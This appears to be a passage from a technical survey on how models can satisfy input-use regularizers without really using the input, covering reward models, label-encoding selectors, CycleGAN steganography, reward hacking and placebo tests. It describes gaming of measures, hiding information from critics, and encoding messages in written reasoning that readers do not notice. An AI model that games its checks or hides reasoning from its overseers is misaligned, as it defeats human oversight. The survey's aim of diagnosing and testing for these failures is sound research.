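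Mao and colleagues tested this on two artificial datasets. In the first, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs, and selection raised a small model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%. For the second, they copied pairs and added a request for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever reversed the preference. The responses alone no longer determine the label of a copied pair, and the prompt supplies a full bit. Ordinary training still produced gaps dominated by the prompt-free part, and RewardBench accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% without the copies. Selection raised it to 51.6%. More varied prompts therefore do not guarantee that ordinary training will use them well.

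On 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, selection raised average accuracy from 72% to 82% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 66% to 75% for a 7-billion-parameter one. RRM, an earlier method that adds new combinations of prompts and responses to the training data, reached 77% and 70%. These gains are large, but they could have another cause, because pairs with a small c often have a small total gap too, and concentrating on pairs that a model still gets wrong can help by itself. A comparison with selection by total gap would separate the two explanations, but the main comparisons are with ordinary training and RRM.

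Mao and colleagues acknowledge that real scores may not split into a sum, so they use c only to select data and do not use the prompt-related part as the reward.

### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a response that addresses a prompt should reveal what the prompt asked. They train a decoder to take a list of the response's features and reconstruct a language model's internal representation of the prompt. The training data contain 20,000 prompts with four responses each, so that the decoder learns what responses to the same prompt have in common rather than the style of any one response.

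The squared reconstruction error s(d,r) is low when the response closely matches the prompt. With the decoder frozen, the error enters the ranking loss as an offset:

L = −ln σ( g + k (s_chosen − s_rejected) ),

where g is the score gap and k is a weight. Suppose g is 2. The strength of the push to widen the gap is 1 minus the probability in the loss, or 0.12 without an offset. If the chosen response matches the prompt better and the offset is −1, the push rises to 0.27. If it matches worse and the offset is +1, the push falls to 0.05.

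The effect seems much cruder with the settings reported for the 9-billion-parameter model. There k is 64,000, and the method drops the offset when the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.005, which happens in about 7% of pairs. If both figures use the same units, a difference of one-sixtieth of that threshold already shifts the gap by about 5 points, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 99%. The model would then train at full strength on pairs where the chosen response matches better and nearly ignore most of the others, which would make the offset a form of data selection, much like the method of Mao and colleagues.

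### What a low reconstruction error means

A low reconstruction error does not show that the score uses the prompt. The decoder takes the response as input, not the score, so s would be the same for a reward model that ignored every prompt. In terms of the Barber–Agakov bound, the decoder is a critic that predicts D from R. Its success is evidence of mutual information between the prompt and the response, which is a property of the data.

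The offset could still make the score depend on the prompt. Lu and colleagues show that the best score under their loss is the ordinary one minus k times the error. Because the error depends on the prompt, a model that learned this score exactly for every pair of prompt and response would have to read the prompt. But training includes only the original pairs. If a decoder can recover the prompt from the response, a large reward model may be able to work out the error from the response alone.

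Their theory that the error doesn't depend on style assumes that a response's representation is the sum of two parts, one that reflects the prompt's intent and one that is independent of the prompt. This assumption is doubtful for length, since the right length depends on the prompt.

In tests, the decoder mostly ignored style. When a language model rewrote good responses to make them longer or more flattering, the original had the lower error in 87.7% of cases. The figure was 79.3% when training used one response per prompt. But chosen responses had a lower error than rejected ones only 48.7% of the time, which is about chance. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the error provides information that human preferences do not. The result also weakens their argument that the offset strengthens the effect of the prompt's intent, because that argument assumes that chosen responses usually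 match the prompt better.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | With the reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.4% | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| Hard chat | 63.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 89.7% | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning | 82.9% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| All pairs | 83.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% |

Safety fell because a refusal can look unrelated to a harmful request, even when refusing is right. The threshold on the offset is meant to limit this. Lu and colleagues also warn that the error may favour answers that are on topic but false. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" reveals the question at least as clearly as "Canberra".

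*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), another causal approach, splits the reward model's representation into a part that determines the score and a part for irrelevant attributes. It uses adversarial training to keep information about the reward out of the second part. This targets biases such as length and flattery, but the score could still depend on the response alone.

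Lu and colleagues tested use of the prompt more directly by comparing two long versions of the same response, one of which drifted off topic. The ordinary model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the model trained with the reconstruction error. The improvement may reflect greater use of the prompt, but a model that ignores the prompt could also give a lower score to a response that changes subject halfway. A stricter test would score the same two responses under two prompts, one answered only by the first response and the other only by the second. A model that ignored the prompt would score the same response higher both times and so be right exactly half the time.

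## How a model can satisfy the regularizer without using the input

A regularizer's value can improve during training while the model's decisions depend on the designated input no more than before. The argument that such gaming will happen has three premises:

1. Training improves a measured quantity, such as an estimate of I(O;D|R).
2. Some models do as well on that quantity as the intended model, although D does not affect their decisions.
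3. Training finds one of these models when it costs less than the intended solution.

Training may raise an estimate of mutual information even when the true value cannot change. In an experiment from *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, two networks encoded the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits and were trained to raise an InfoNCE or NWJ estimate of the mutual information between the two codes. Both networks were one-to-one functions by design, so the true value stayed the same. Training still raised both the estimate and the accuracy of a simple classifier that read the digit from the code. In LangForce, by contrast, the stop-gradient kept training from acting on the comparison in the reported ratio.

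A code can also have maximal mutual information with the input and still be useless. The same researchers trained another one-to-one network to make digits hard to read from its code. The simple classifier then did worse on this code than on raw pixels, where it scored about 85%, although the code's mutual information was still at its maximum.

### An offset that records the prompt

Suppose a reward model ignores the prompt and gives each response a quality score q(r), in multiples of 0.1 points. There are 1,024 equally likely prompts, numbered from 0 to 1,023, and the response is independent of the prompt. The model then adds a tiny offset based on the prompt's number d:

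O = q(r) + 0.00001 d.

The offset is at most 0.01023 points, so the digits after the first decimal place reveal the prompt's number. I(O;D), I(O;D|R) and causal strength all rise from 0 to their maximum of log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. The table shows an example in which responses A and B have quality scores of 3.2 and 2.9.

| Prompt number | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
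| 0 | 3.20000 | 2.90000 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 12 | 3.20012 | 2.90012 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 700 | 3.20700 | 2.90700 | 0.3 | 57% |

The offset cancels whenever the model compares two responses to the same prompt, so the ranking loss stays the same, while a reward of β I(O;D|R) lowers the total loss by 10β. The offset doesn't affect later training either. With a drift penalty of weight κ = 0.02, the offset for prompt 700 multiplies the weight of every response by 1.42, and normalizing the probabilities removes this shared factor.

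Adding noise to the score does not solve the problem. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points would cut the information to less than 0.00003 bits, but the model could then recover nearly all 10 bits by adding 10 times the prompt's number to each score, which would not increase the ranking loss. A penalty on large scores would discourage this. Without noise, the exact information is almost meaningless, because nearly any network that reads the prompt gives each prompt a slightly different score, so the information would be close to 10 bits before the regularizer had any effect.

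Measuring information in the preference prevents this workaround. Let R be the pair of responses and let W record which one wins. The offset does not affect the chance of winning, so I(W;D|R) is zero. If A instead leads by 4 points under half of the prompts and trails by 4 under the others, I(W;D|R) is 0.87 bits.

The model could still get some of this reward by varying its confidence. If A leads by 4 points under half of the prompts and by 0.4 under the rest, I(W;D|R) is 0.19 bits, although A is ahead under every prompt. If A is always the right choice, varying the lead this way makes the ranking loss 0.36 bits higher than a constant lead of 4 points would, so it improves the overall objective only when β is above about 1.9.

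The preference could also depend on an irrelevant feature of the prompt, such as whether it has an even number of words. Labels penalize this on the original pairs but not on shuffled ones, which engineers need when each pair of responses appears under only one prompt.

### Four kinds of gaming

| Failure | Effect on the measure | What the model is really doing |
|---|---|---|
| Worse reference prediction | the gap between predictions with and without D grows | using D no more than before |
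| D encoded where it does not matter | information about D rises | making the same decisions |
| B hidden from a weak critic | estimated information about B falls | keeping B in a form the critic cannot read |
| Constant output | information about B falls to zero | ignoring every input |

A worse reference prediction may have contributed to PAPO's collapse. The prompt offset encodes D where it does not matter, and a language model could similarly encode information in its written reasoning in a way that readers do not notice. New classifiers recovered traits that adversarial training seemed to have removed because those traits had only been hidden.

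A constant output can satisfy only regularizers that penalize information, because it contains no information to reward. Suppose a balanced binary label agrees with B 95% of the time. A representation that identifies the label has no task loss but contains 0.71 bits of information about B. A constant representation contains none and has a task loss of 1 bit, so its total loss is lower when the penalty weight β is above 1.4. Engineers can easily detect this failure from the model's accuracy.

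### Selectors that encode the label

Some explanation methods train two networks together. A selector sees the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor sees only those features, with the others masked. Training maximizes

E[log q(y | selected features)] − λ × (number of selected features).

Adding H(Y) to the first term gives a Barber–Agakov lower bound on the information that the selection holds about the label. The prediction is meant to depend on the values of the selected features (D here), but the predictor also receives their positions (R).

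*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the selector can encode the label in the positions of the features it selects. The selector itself classifies the input, then picks a feature reserved for that class. The paper proved that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature. In a picture of a digit with 784 pixels, the position of one pixel can carry up to 9.6 bits, while identifying the digit takes only 3.3 bits.

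They confirmed this on handwritten digits with two existing methods, L2X and INVASE. To measure how much information the selected pixels carry without a code, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with about half of the pixels masked at random. Their method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random masks, so the selector and predictor cannot learn a shared code. BASE-X uses REAL-X's optimization procedure but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

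| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% accuracy is about what a model would get by always answering "1", the most common digit. The evaluator was almost never trained on images with only one unmasked pixel, which could lower its accuracy, but one pixel cannot reveal much about a digit anyway.

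The same thing happened with chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with the evaluator. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether their selections showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a test that does not depend on how the code works. A selection encodes the label if knowing that the selector picked those features provides information about the label beyond what their values provide. In one example, a, b and c are fair coin flips. The label matches a 90% of the time when c is 1, and matches b 90% of the time when c is 0. A selector that uses c to choose between a and b never selects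 c itself. The selected value alone predicts the label 70% of the time, but someone who also knows how the selector chooses can predict it 90% of the time. The choice adds 0.15 bits of information about the label.

Puli and colleagues prove that the selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never has a code. But if the selector may pick only one feature, EVAL-X can score a selection with a code above one without, as it does here when the alternative is to select c. Their score, STRIPE-X, adds a penalty for the extra information, and they used it to find encoding in language models' explanations of movie-review sentiment.

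A code can also use words that are themselves informative. For example, a selector could pick "terrible" from a sentence about the reviewer's day to signal that the film was bad. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations built from a model's predicted label and the words most typical of that label, without any other information about how the model worked. With ten tokens per movie review, EVAL-X's accuracy on these explanations was 83.7%, high enough to pass its test for encoding.

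Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found similar codes in text. One selector picked a full stop to mark a review as positive about a beer's appearance. They also trained a predictor on 10% of each text, selected without regard to the label, and its training accuracy reached about 95%. A predictor trained on full texts scored about 58% on the same fragments. They take this as evidence of a spurious code, but the first predictor did poorly on new reviews, so it may have memorized the training fragments.

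Their better evidence comes from an attacker network that looks for parts of a negative review that the predictor labels positive, and parts of a positive review that it labels negative. The attacker usually succeeded against predictors trained in the ordinary way. When they trained the predictor to give each class a probability of 50% on the attacker's selections, the success rate fell to about 50%. Overlap with the words that people had marked as relevant rose in all nine settings of the beer tests, in one case from 48.8% to 57.8%. However, each text experiment used only one random seed.

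### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN translates between two kinds of image without needing matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. Two further networks check whether the results look real, and a cycle loss penalizes any difference between a photograph x and its reconstruction:

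‖G(F(x)) − x‖.

Low reconstruction error requires the map to contain a lot of information about the photograph, so the cycle loss works much like a reward for I(O;D), where D is the photograph and O is the map. The designers hoped that the visible content of the map would carry this information.

The reconstructions were too accurate to have come from the map's visible content alone. One exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed the roof as solid grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in parts that had looked empty.

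They then damaged the maps to find where the information was. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changed neighbouring pixels together, had little effect, so most of the information was in the fine pattern, not the visible map.

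The pattern behaved like an encoding of the photograph. Chu and colleagues added a tree to a photograph of a field at each of two places separately, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, both trees appeared in the reconstruction. They could also make G produce almost any chosen photograph by adding an invisible pattern to an unrelated map. The required pattern became weaker as training continued, which suggests that G was becoming sensitive to fainter signals.

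The intended solution could not have achieved a low cycle loss, because many photographs match the same map. A map does not normally show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so G cannot recover these details from it. Hiding them in the map was the only way to reduce the loss further. The hidden channel can be large. An image of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, can store 196,608 bits if each value encodes one bit by taking one of two adjacent levels.

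Chu and colleagues suggest adding a fourth channel to the map for details the map cannot show. This would remove the need to hide them, but it would not make the visible map more accurate.

### When training finds the cheaper solution

Training does not always reach the solution with the lowest loss. In one of Jethani and colleagues' tests on artificial data, one feature determined which of the others affected the label. In theory, the jointly trained methods should leave that feature out, because the choice of the others already reveals it. But they selected it in 24–62% of cases, partly because training had not reached the optimum and partly because L2X had room for features it did not need. REAL-X selected it in every case.

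Whether a model exploits a flaw in the regularizer also depends on its existing abilities. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with imperfect automatic checks, notes that a language model cannot exploit a flaw if it never produces the output that triggers it. Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A regularizer that worked for one model may therefore fail for another that is more capable or was trained differently.

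*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure M that is the sum of the goal G and an error. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, selecting for higher M raises G by about half as much as it raises M. If the error has heavier tails than G, meaning that extreme values are more common, the highest values of M come mostly from error, and G can fall as M rises.

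Some information rewards resemble the heavy-tailed case because the error can keep growing after the useful part reaches its limit. A binary preference can hold at most 1 bit about the prompt, but a score offset can hold 10, and PAPO's reference error has no limit. Capping the measured value at what a model could achieve by using the input as intended removes the incentive to go further, but it does not help if gaming the measure is also the easier way to reach the cap.

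### Placebo controls

A regularizer may raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to D. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, using HINT and SCR, two training methods that make a model's answers more sensitive to the parts of an image that people consider relevant. They replaced these parts with irrelevant or random ones and measured accuracy on the second version of VQA-CP, a test in which the usual answers differ from those in training.

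| Image regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The placebos worked as well as the real cues. Accuracy was 48.9% with a term that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that all these methods helped by making the model fit its training data less well, which reduced its reliance on the question alone. With HINT and SCR, training accuracy fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%, and accuracy also fell on a dataset where the usual answers did not change between training and test.

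Models trained with relevant cues based more of their correct answers on relevant regions than the placebo models did, but the share was still only 30% for HINT and 20% for SCR. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that faulty data hid the benefits. In one dataset, a common matching method marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 were. The placebo results show that HINT and SCR did not need correct cues to raise accuracy on this test, but they don't rule out a benefit from better cues.

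Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that VQA-CP's reversal of the usual answers also makes it easy to exploit. For most methods, researchers had chosen the settings using the test data. Teney, Kafle and colleagues built a guesser that ignores the image and favours answers that were rare in training for each type of question. They also tested a regularizer that pairs each question with a random image and lowers the probability of the correct answer for that pair, which rewards the model for predicting differently with the right image than with a wrong one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

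| Method | Held-out data like the training data | VQA-CP test, all | Test, yes-or-no | Test, varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| Inverted guessing | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 0.0 |
| Random-image term, weight 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 46.0 |
| Random-image term, weight 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 44.2 |

Increasing the weight from 5 to 12 raised the overall test score by 4.2 points, but accuracy on questions with varied answers fell by 1.8 points. The model had mostly learned to avoid the usual answer. At a weight of 5, the 2.0-point gain on varied answers may reflect some real improvement. Researchers usually checked ordinary performance by retraining the model on a more balanced dataset. There, even the higher weight lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points. Testing the same trained model on both kinds of data showed a drop of 10.5 points.

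More recent work has found a similar effect in language models trained by reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

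Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have already seen the problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation and identifies network layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead emphasizes a common training rule that limits the size of each update. With random rewards, updates under this rule mainly change the model's entropy, so they can make it more confident without teaching it anything about correctness.

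*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. It compares training on random tokens with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the results differ sharply. Even without a real problem or a meaningful reward, an instruction can bring out useful behaviour that training then reinforces. An information reward could also reinforce such behaviour as a side effect.

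*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* reports training two types of encoder to reach the same estimated mutual information, either 2 or 4 nats. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, produced clearly better representations than plain networks, though both types reached about 94% accuracy when trained with labels. In another comparison, a more powerful critic gave a tighter bound but a worse representation. The methods' success therefore depended more on network design than on the amount of mutual information.

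### Tests for each failure

No single test detects every failure, but four inexpensive ones cover most of them.

| Test | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Swap D and compare decisions | score offsets, unused inputs, constant outputs | decisions that change for the wrong reason, B hidden in T |
| Freeze the model and train a new critic or reference | B hidden from the old critic, a worsened reference | information the new critic cannot read, D encoded where it does not matter |
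| Replace the regularizer with a placebo | gains from side effects | gaming that leaves accuracy unchanged |
| Test the same model on ordinary and shifted data | reliance on the shortcut that changed | shortcuts that did not change |

A swap test must compare a reward model's decisions rather than its scores, and it needs correct answers for both versions of D. Otherwise the model could pass by adding an offset to its scores for each prompt or by responding to an irrelevant word.

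Swapping D would not have revealed that CycleGAN relied on a hidden pattern, because its visible maps also change with the photograph. Adding noise or compression did reveal this, because it removed the pattern and left the visible map almost intact. Engineers can similarly change a selected pixel's value but not its position, or paraphrase a model's written reasoning, and check whether the answer depends on the content that people can see.

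A new critic should be a different type of model from the one used in training. For a selector, the critic should train on random selections, because a critic trained on the selector's own choices would learn the selector's code. For a method like PAPO, a new reference model should learn to predict the frozen model's responses from the question and the masked image. If the measured difference shrinks sharply with the new reference, much of the original difference came from a bad reference.

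A placebo should keep everything about the regularizer except its connection to D. For PAPO, a placebo could compare an unrelated image with its own masked copy, which would keep the extra computation and some of the effect on entropy. The comparison also needs several runs. If the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is 1 point, five runs of each version give a standard error of 0.63 points for the difference, which is enough to detect a gain of 2 points but not a gain below 1 point.

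When testing on shifted data, engineers should choose β without using the shifted test set, or they may select a model that exploits that particular shift. They also need to test more than one kind of shift. A robot policy tested only with new object positions could still ignore the object's name, and one tested only with new names could still reach for the position it learned in training.
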